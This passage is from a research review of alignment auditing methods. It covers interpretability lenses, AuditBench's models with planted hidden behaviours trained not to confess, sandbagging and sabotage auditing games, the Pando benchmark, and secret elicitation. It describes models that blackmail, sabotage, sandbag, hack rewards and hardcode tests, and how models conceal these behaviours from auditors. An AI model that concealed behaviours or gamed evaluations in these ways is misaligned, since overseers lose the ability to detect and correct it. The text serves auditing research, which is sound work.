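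This comes close to the problem of model B. It suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, which its ordinary answers could not have established. Recognising the test was not the only cause, since the model still refrained from blackmail in 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds. The evidence that the model might resort to blackmail is the 13 transcripts, not the word "leverage", which appeared in the lens even when the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers describe the model as considering coercion, and the word supports no stronger conclusion.

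The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model connects them. Similarly, "regulation" and "bad" could come from "regulation is bad", "he thinks regulation is bad" or "bad regulation needs fixing".

An auditor may not know how to interpret the words in the lens even when nothing in the prompt explains them. Marks and colleagues had built a model organism that tries to get high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. When Gurnee and colleagues examined it, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. This rules out the prompt as the source of the words, but the researchers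 knew the objective before they looked. An auditor who didn't know it would have found "reward" and "bias" among words like "chat" and "assistant", and would have had to guess whether the model was pursuing reward or had merely learned a lot about it.

A second model organism gives more reason to take this ambiguity seriously. Its developers trained it first on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat on a large share of them. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the lens output after training on the documents alone, and they became more common after reinforcement learning. The words may reflect an early disposition to cheat, or an association between the model and cheating that it learned from the documents.

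### From an active feature to an aim

In the AuditBench case, suppose the auditor sees a feature labelled "criticism of regulation" become active and concludes that the model opposes regulation. That conclusion requires two inferences.

The first inference is from *activity to content*. The auditor sees that the feature is active and infers that the model is representing criticism of regulation. The label might be wrong, since the feature might respond to any complaint about government, or to the style of opinion columns. The auditor can check by writing new passages that separate these possibilities, such as a complaint about road repairs and a dry legal argument against an AI bill. This doesn't require knowing the model's aims, because a person can read each passage and say what it contains. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable when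 its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The first inference is safe for a feature that meets this standard.

In the second step, from *content to aim*, the auditor goes from "the model is representing criticism of regulation" to "the model opposes regulation." Even a perfect label does not justify this step. The feature could be active because a user has pasted in an article attacking a bill and asked for a summary, or because the user has asked why a lobbyist opposes the bill and the model is representing the lobbyist's aim. It could also be active because the model is looking for a way to turn the user against the bill. The model has the aim that the auditor suspects only in the last case.

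There is evidence that models use the same representations across such cases. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the AI assistant. In their own examples, "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens both when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated and when Claude Opus 4.6 was itself being deceptive, passing off another AI agent's approval as a human's.

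An auditor can rule out some innocent explanations. If the feature stays active when no one has mentioned regulation, the text is not the source. If it stays active when the prompt contains no critic whose views the model might be describing, it is less likely to represent someone else's opinion. The auditor can also suppress the feature, but a change in the model's answer would be inconclusive, because the model also needs to represent a critic's argument to summarise it honestly. A better test would be to ask the model for neutral assessments of many different bills. If suppressing the feature made those assessments consistently more favourable, while suppressing unrelated features did not, opposition to regulation would be a good explanation.

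That test would be convincing largely because of what the model wrote across many settings. Marks and colleagues define objectives by such behaviour, so on their definition an auditor cannot complete the second inference from activations alone. The feature is still useful as a lead, as in AuditBench, where the auditor used it to decide what to ask about.

If no such feature is active, the auditor has less evidence. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens can read all strategic or misaligned processing. They found that models can carry out automatic tasks without using the representations it reads, and suggest that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might work the same way.

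## What auditing games with planted behaviours measure

Auditing games can measure how often an auditor who follows up an active feature reaches the right conclusion about a model, because the red team knows what behaviour it planted. The red team first checks that the model shows the behaviour, then usually trains the model not to admit to it, since otherwise an auditor could simply ask. The auditors get a set of tools and a time limit, and a judge compares their conclusions with the red team's description.

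Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, using the reward-seeking model organism described earlier. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which reuses the game, describes the target as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation that drives dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Anthropic's AuditBench paper reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden motivation.

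Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but four attempts give little idea of how often. Even if the teams' results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result doesn't show how they would have done on a different one.

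### Replacing the human teams with agents

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again and there are few expert auditors to recruit. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposed giving the work to agents, which are language models that use tools on their own over many steps. An agent can start each run with no knowledge of earlier runs, so researchers can add a tool, run the agent many times and see whether its success rate changes.

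The first agent, an investigator, could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the reward-seeking game in 13% of runs. Because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, the researchers then ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so they warn that the results may be unrepresentative, although they took precautions against overfitting.

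A second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. This is an easier job than the investigator's, because the agent is told what to look for. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

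### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A tool that helps with one target may not help with another, so AuditBench varies both the planted behaviour and the training. All 56 models in its main suite are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, as when a model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

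Anthropic planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker tried to make each model confess, and another language model rewrote the confessions to remove the admission. The weaker form of this training taught the model to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stronger form also taught it to avoid the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

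When Anthropic released the benchmark, it reported that before this second stage, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of held-out prompts and the models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. The second stage cut these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always write system prompts and chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model judges that any of the guesses matches that behaviour. Each set-up gets 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

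Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target. *Prefilling* makes the target begin its reply with words the agent chooses. *User sampling* makes the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. In the *scaffolded* version of each tool, an auxiliary model writes varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results. Another tool lets the agent read 50 transcripts from Petri, a separate automated agent that probes models for concerning behaviour.

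| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The 58.0% rate for scaffolded text completion depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. On models trained on documents, the rate was 86.6% with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. The difference makes sense because the document-trained models had learned from reports describing PRISM-4's behaviour, and text completion encourages a model to produce documents. In many successful runs, the tool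 may have recovered a description of the behaviour from the training text. An auditor of an ordinary model cannot assume that the training data included an accurate description of the model's hidden flaws.

### When the internal tools helped

Five of the 12 extra tools used the target's internals: two kinds of steering vector, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

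In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training, the average success rate across all set-ups was 22.2%. The agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The strongest evidence for the internal tools comes from the easiest version of the model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Internal evidence clearly helped, but the agent also succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses the model's internals.

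This one model also has a large effect on the averages. The easiest group has only 14 models, so going from 1 success to 14 on a single model adds 5.8 points to the group's success rate with activation oracles. The model was also one of 12, out of the 56, that Anthropic had used to develop and tune its tools. The case is therefore good evidence that an internal reading can point an investigator in the right direction, but weaker evidence about how the same tools would perform on a model their developers had never seen. All 12 development models had the weaker training against confession, which may explain part of the gap between the groups with weaker and stronger training.

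None of the internal tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded user sampling did. When the target had to write the user's messages, it generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. With the weaker training, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the conversation version.

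### Evidence that the agent does not use

Anthropic also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether their output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and the transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent barely uses the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to come up with many good inputs itself.

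A tool can also lead the agent to do less of what was already working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. On the model that withholds information to protect animals, they succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. But on the model that defers to users even when the users are wrong, the summaries raised the number of successes from 17 to 41.

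In other runs, the agent saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread evidence that didn't come from a model's internals. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows more and more enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents took this for sycophancy.

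An AuditBench score therefore measures the tool and the investigator together. An agent may fail even when the tool's reading is correct, though Anthropic expects the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. An agent may also succeed with a useless reading, because it could have found the behaviour by chatting with the model. Comparing success rates with and without a tool fairly measures the tool's practical value to this agent, but not how often the tool's individual readings are true, which an auditor would need to know before relying on one.

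### What a 58% success rate refers to

The 58% figure estimates the probability that this agent, using scaffolded text completion, includes a model's planted behaviour among its ten guesses, given that Anthropic planted the behaviour in one of these ways. Changing any of these conditions could change the number substantially.

The mix of models matters because the average weights four kinds of training equally, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows which kind best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. Anthropic also warns that narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, may make planted behaviours easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely.

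Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier, since wrong guesses are not penalised. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could submit ten of them for every model, without examining any of the models, and succeed 71% of the time, which is better than any of the 13 set-ups. The scores are informative only if the investigator has to think of the hypotheses itself. This may become harder to ensure now that the list is public, because a later investigator could have learned it in training.

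The answer key can also be incomplete or wrong. The base model has quirks of its own, so an agent may report a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it. Anthropic checked the planted behaviours by running each model through 50 scenarios, and all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama model. The smaller versions of the benchmark built on another model, Qwen3-14B, are less reliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a preregistered test of whether these models clearly showed their documented behaviour, and only 7 of 13 passed. An investigator who reported no such behaviour in one of the other six might have been right. This doesn't undermine the main results, which come from the Llama models.

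Most importantly for an audit of intent, the answer key usually describes a behaviour rather than a motive. An agent succeeds on the hardcoding model by reporting that the model hardcodes answers, even if the agent cannot explain why. Some AuditBench descriptions include a motive, such as that of a model described as secretly wanting users to become attached to it, but most do not. The reward-seeking game was more demanding because investigators had to name the objective behind the behaviours.

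An audit can uncover a model's planted behaviours without identifying the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to a replica of the reward-seeking model and asked 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never said that it was trying to maximise reward-model scores. Under most AuditBench keys, these 16 answers would count as successes, but an auditor who had them in the original game would still have had to infer the objective.

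### Clean models and false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator must always submit ten guesses, so it cannot report that it found nothing wrong. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

That omission matters a great deal because methods with the same detection rate can differ widely in how many of their flags are correct. In the invented population from earlier, 950 models passed a behavioural test and 50 of them resembled model B. A method that flags 58% of the bad models would catch 29. If it also flagged 1% of the 900 good ones, it would raise 9 false alarms, and 76% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 20% of the good ones, it would raise 180 false alarms, and only 14% of its flags would be correct.

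The 2025 reward-seeking game had the same limitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, describes a game about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its capabilities during an evaluation. The researchers note that, unlike in earlier blinded games, the red team could build benign models to provoke false alarms.

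The red team supplied three benign models and two sandbagging models, which underperformed unless their input contained a password. The red team had to show that the password raised a sandbagger's score by at least 10 percentage points on some task, which gave the game a solid answer key. The benign models could have harmless peculiarities, such as overusing double negatives, but could not lose more than 5 points on any task in the game.

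In the first phase, three or four investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and at 25% for a sandbagger called Cedar, which they considered the only model fit to deploy. One benign model, which they rated at 95%, was a copy of their small trusted reference model, padded with layers that do nothing. These probabilities are probably exaggerated, because they had to put at least 90% on a sandbagger to win, but the investigators did find the copy's behaviour suspicious.

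The deception probes did better than the team's overall judgement. They gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But they also fired on double negatives, which the red team had trained into one benign model and the other sandbagger. The investigators noticed this but had no straightforward way to correct for it. They were also unsure whether the probes had picked up deception at all, so they gave the probes little weight. They could tell only after the game, when they knew the answers, that trusting the probes on Cedar would have been right.

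In the second phase, the investigators could train the models. They did not have time to train the padded copy, but they trained each of the others on a single correct solution to a task and looked for large improvements. Cedar improved sharply, and they correctly raised their estimate that it was sandbagging to 96%. They also correctly cleared one benign model, but they wrongly cleared the second sandbagger because they ran out of time to train it on the one task where it was underperforming. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly. With more time, they would probably have caught the second sandbagger, since later training raised its score on that task by 35 points. More time would not have removed every false alarm, because some benign models improved too. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate error rates from these results because they had only one team of investigators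 and ten models, including five from a practice round.

The auditor did much better in a later game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

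The agent alone would have identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this got lost in summaries and averages of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

This audit relied on behaviour, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing from auditors. In one transcript, a model's reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The result is reassuring about saboteurs of that kind but is little evidence about a model like B. Two correctly cleared models also don't establish a low rate of false alarms, because even if the true rate were 78%, an auditor would still clear both about 5% of the time.

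An introspection adapter can score well on AuditBench and still raise frequent false alarms. With an adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the revised AuditBench results put scaffolded text completion at 58.0%, so the adapter has almost no lead. Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter has a high false positive rate. On models without the behaviours it was trained to report, it tends to report them anyway, especially on the original model before any behaviour has been planted.

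When tested on the two sandbaggers from the UK game, the adapter described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% on similar AuditBench models that do not sandbag. One such response would therefore roughly double the odds that a model is sandbagging. That is useful evidence, but an auditor who didn't know the 15.8% figure could easily treat a single response as conclusive.

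Kane and colleagues also show how a comparison with clean models can change the interpretation of a result. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the replies, and paired each with a control that behaved well regardless. They then tried ten attacks meant to bring out the hidden behaviour, collecting 100 replies per attack from each model. Under these attacks, the misbehaving models and their controls showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, a researcher could have counted the misbehaving models' bad replies as detections.

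## Whether internal tools add information beyond questioning the model

Tests of internal tools also need a control, in which an auditor questions the same model without them. In AuditBench, activation oracles helped the investigator identify the model that opposes AI regulation, but scaffolded prompting helped slightly more. The oracles may have revealed something the model would never have disclosed, or they may have revealed only what a good prompt would have. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. If prompting alone would have revealed a behaviour, finding it with an internal tool doesn't show that the tool read anything hidden.

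Model B is the case in which prompting fails. A tool that works only on models that would have revealed their aims under questioning doesn't help with Model B. If a benchmark doesn't control the amount of questioning, researchers can't use it to distinguish such a tool from one that detects concealed aims.

### A limit on what an internal signal can add

Suppose an auditor has to predict a model's yes-or-no answer to a new input. Zhong and colleagues use these symbols:

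- X is the new input, and Y is the model's answer to it (1 for yes, 0 for no).
- D is the set of questions the auditor has already asked, with the model's answers.
- V is any explanation the auditor has got out of the model.
- W is the output of a white-box tool.

Acc\*(D, V) is the highest proportion of correct predictions that any method could reach from D, V and X. Acc\*(D, V, W) is the highest proportion it could reach with W as well. The researchers prove that

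0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the reduction is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If W adds no information about Y, the gain is zero, even if the tool's output looks impressive.

The lower limit holds because a predictor can always ignore W. The upper limit holds because the best strategy is to predict the more probable answer, so W can help only by shifting the answers' probabilities. The gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average shift, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift that a given amount of information can produce.

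The actual gain can be well below this ceiling. Suppose the auditor already thinks "yes" is 70% likely, and the tool moves that to 60% or 80%, equally often. The tool supplies about 0.024 nats of information, so the bound allows accuracy to rise by up to 11 percentage points. But the auditor predicts "yes" either way, so accuracy stays at 70%.

The bound also depends on how many questions the auditor may ask. An auditor who could put X itself to the model would see the answer, so W would add no information. By this measure, an internal tool can beat questioning only when the auditor can ask few questions, or when nobody can find the question that matters or ask it safely.

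### Planted rules with true, false and missing explanations

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues trained models to follow hidden rules and controlled what each model would reveal if asked. They finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, to decide whether to buy a car, choose a film or flag a policy violation. Each copy's rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses at most four of ten named fields. For example, a one-field tree might recommend any used car. In the policy scenario, the fields include the level of oversight and whether the system is in evaluation or deployment, so a planted rule can be a crude version of model B's.

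A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give the true rule as their reason. The rest learned to give a confident but misleading reason, taken from a *distractor* rule that shared no fields with the true one.

GPT-5.1 was given each model's answers to ten random inputs and, in most set-ups, one other kind of evidence about those inputs. It then wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 used to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. To get an explanation from the model, the researchers started its reply with its answer and the word "because" and let it continue. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

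| Evidence added to the ten labelled examples | Explanation absent | Explanation faithful | Explanation misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prompted explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

The confounder appears in the faithful models, where asking the model gains 8.8 points over the labelled examples alone and relevance patching gains 6.4. The gain from relevance patching therefore doesn't by itself show that reading internals adds information beyond questioning. On the other models, asking helps little or makes results worse, and relevance patching has the best average. Its lead over the examples alone was largest when the auditor had few of them, at about 10 points with three examples instead of ten on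 the models with absent or misleading explanations.

These figures do not directly measure the gain in the formula. The agents that received a tool's output did not also receive the model's explanation, so the faithful column compares the tool with the explanation rather than showing what the tool would add to it. The formula also concerns the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 was not. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and took a majority vote. It averaged 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions without looking inside any model. The program had an advantage because its design relied on the rule being a tree, but it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the misleading models. Part of the tool's lead may therefore come from helping a language model find a rule that the examples already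 supported.

The fields the agents named provide better evidence of an internal signal. The researchers scored these with F1, which combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named. When explanations were absent, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with examples alone. Knowing the fields was often not enough to predict the answers, because the agent also needed the numerical thresholds and the way the conditions combined. On four-field rules, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

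### Which field is present and which field decides

Zhong and colleagues then examined the tools' scores directly, without a language model to interpret them. On 80 of the car models, they took each tool's score for five fields, such as brand and colour, and calculated how much of the variation in scores they could explain by which field it was. They then measured how much more they could explain by adding the field's value, and finally by adding whether the model's rule used the field.

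| Tool | Which field it is | Field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by distinctive features | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |

The logit lens therefore favours certain fields in every model, almost regardless of the rule. The sparse autoencoder has a similar problem. On an average input, feature labels mentioned the car's condition about 123 times when the rule used condition and 110 times when it did not. An auditor who saw all those labels would learn that the input described a car's condition, which was already plain from reading it. In one model that recommended used cars, relevance patching gave condition the highest score, 7.85, although price came close behind at 6.82. (Another version of the autoencoder, which ranked features by their gradients,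 tracked neither the fields nor the rule.)

This is another example of the gap between content and aim, in a setting where researchers can measure it. It is unclear how far these results extend beyond a two-billion-parameter model with tabular inputs. Each field in Pando has its own words in the prompt, so a gradient method can add up the scores for those words, but a motive has no corresponding words to score. In a recap of the project, Zhong and colleagues trust the negative results more than the positive ones for this reason.

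The negative results also have limits, because the autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma model and not retrained on the finetuned copies. They may have no feature for a made-up rule about car prices, but they may well have one for deception, which is a common subject in ordinary training text. The paper argues that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Pando is an easy test in some respects, but it may be unfair to tools that rely on concepts a model already had.

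### Secrets that a prompt can draw out

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in larger models that held secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to disclose it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another followed an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The third answered as though the user were a woman, or in some versions a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

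The auditor was a small language model. It was given the type of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange and a given technique's output. The table shows its scores when the prompt directly asked for the secret.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Best tool for reading activations | 4% | 52% | 87% |
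| Prefilled reply | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

The scores for the encoded instruction are GPT-4's similarity ratings for the best of five guesses, and the other scores are the share of correct guesses. Reading activations clearly helped in two of the settings, but a well-chosen prompt helped more. The encoded instruction was barely concealed, since it was in the prompt. The researchers had to choose an auditor that could not decode Base64, because a more capable one could have read the instruction.

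On ordinary prompts, the best activation tools raised the auditor's score from 42% to 85% for the secret word, from 24% to 49% for the instruction and from 52% to 85% for gender. When the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, without the added training, the scores were 30%, 27% and 50%, so the useful signal came largely from what training had added. This control does not address the elicitation confounder, because a tool can correctly read a secret that the model would also have revealed in response to the right prompt.

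The secret word is an exception. When someone demanded the word, almost no method worked. Cywiński and colleagues think the model could refuse without representing the word internally, which left little in its activations to read. Training had also strongly suppressed the English word, so prefilling failed, though asking for the word in another language worked notably better. A failure to elicit information may therefore reflect the choice of prompt, and a benchmark that tried only one prompt would underestimate how much questioning can reveal.

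Prefilling also worked well partly because the researchers could tune it. They tried ten openings on the gender models, with success rates from 45% to 88%. Because they knew the answers, they could pick the best opening, just as they could pick the best layer to read. An auditor of an unfamiliar model can't do that. Also, starting a reply with "Your gender is" will probably get an answer even from a model that has no settled view of the user's gender.

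The study also shows how a benchmark can overstate how well internal tools work. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secret. This left many traces of the secret in the activations and made the tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

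### Interpretability tools that see only outputs

Some methods use interpretability tools without reading the internals of the model under investigation. *Model diffing* looks for systematic differences between two models, such as a model before and after further training. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of doing this from the models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists differences between each pair of replies, the researchers group the recurring ones, and a language model summarises each group. The other method passes the replies through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies.

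Both methods use only text that the two models wrote. If the autoencoder finds a difference, that shows its features are useful for sorting text, but not that it has detected anything hidden inside either model.

The autoencoder didn't sort text much better than the simple method. For a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice, both methods found that the model gave harmful advice. The simple method's description identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of new prompts. The autoencoder's closest description applied to 17.2% and was right 96.5% of the time. Only the simple method detected that the trained model's replies were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the autoencoder's descriptions averaged 72% accuracy and the simple method's averaged 63%, but the autoencoder's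 often concerned details such as the characters used to draw tables.

Neither method detected that a model from Cywiński and colleagues' work assumes its user is a woman. The assumption hardly showed in the replies. Kempf and colleagues judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts likely to bring it out, and even on those, fewer than 7% of replies assumed a female user, with no significant difference from the original model. They suggest that someone with access to the model's internals might have found it. This is plausible because, in the secrets study, a sparse autoencoder helped an auditor guess the gender from ordinary exchanges. But that auditor knew the secret was a gender, and the researchers had chosen to read the activations at words like "I" and "my". Nobody has shown that an auditor with internal tools and no such hint would have thought to look for an assumption about gender.

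### Judging an internal tool by the behaviour it predicts

Pando's evidence for an internal signal comes from the model's behaviour. The paper credits a tool when it helps an agent predict the model's answers. The field scores also depend on behaviour, though less obviously. To decide which fields mattered, the researchers changed each field's value 10,000 times and counted the field as relevant if the model's answer changed more than 1% of the time.

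This is not a defect for the question Pando addresses. The predictions concern inputs whose answers the agent has not seen, so it cannot score well by repeating the transcript, and a reading that sounds insightful but predicts nothing earns no credit. If an objective is a pattern of behaviour across many settings, as Marks and colleagues define it, a correct account of it should predict behaviour in settings the auditor has not tried.

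Pando's score is weak evidence that a tool can read intent. Pando draws its test inputs from the same source as the ten examples, so it does not test for behavior like model B's, which changes on inputs that evaluators do not produce. Two accounts of a model's motive would also receive the same score if they predicted the same answers. And the researchers get their answer key by running the model on the test inputs, which an auditor could also do.

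Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, acknowledge this last problem in their own study. They examined behaviours that nobody had planted, such as unexpected coding errors, and edited prompts and resampled the model to see which edits changed the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the effect of each edit, either from the transcript alone or with five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of these tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. This fits Pando's finding that many tools report what is present in a model rather than what determines its behaviour, though the study did not test the gradient methods that did best in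 Pando.

Anthropic also uses such tools to make claims about what a model believed, for instance that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not believed this. An experiment could test this, although they warn that it is often difficult to change one suspected cause without changing anything else. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive until the tools do better on such tests.

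## What counts as a true label for a model's intent

Researchers who score an auditing game treat the answer key as true. In AuditBench, the key usually describes a behaviour, which Anthropic could check by running the model. A key that names an aim is harder to justify because the same behaviour could have different causes. A model that hardcodes test answers may be aiming to pass the tests, following a habit that certain prompts trigger, or imitating the kind of AI that cheats.

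*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem for *deception detectors*, methods that would flag deceptive intent without necessarily needing behavioural evidence. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist and that this is the main obstacle to progress. They define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Because the definition refers to an attempt and a purpose, applying it to a transcript requires a view about what the model believed and wanted.

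### Reflexes and plans

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. In *passive deception*, the misleading signal is built into the deceiver. A stick insect cannot help looking like a twig. In *conditioned deception*, the behaviour responds to circumstances but works like a reflex or a habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playing in the garden. In *tactical deception*, the deceiver acts to influence someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold, and she would play differently if she expected a call.

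Model B answers helpfully because of what it expects evaluators to conclude, which makes it a tactical deceiver. Many of the models that researchers use as stand-ins for B may not be tactical deceivers. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, it misleads those users, but it is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make them believe anything. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared.

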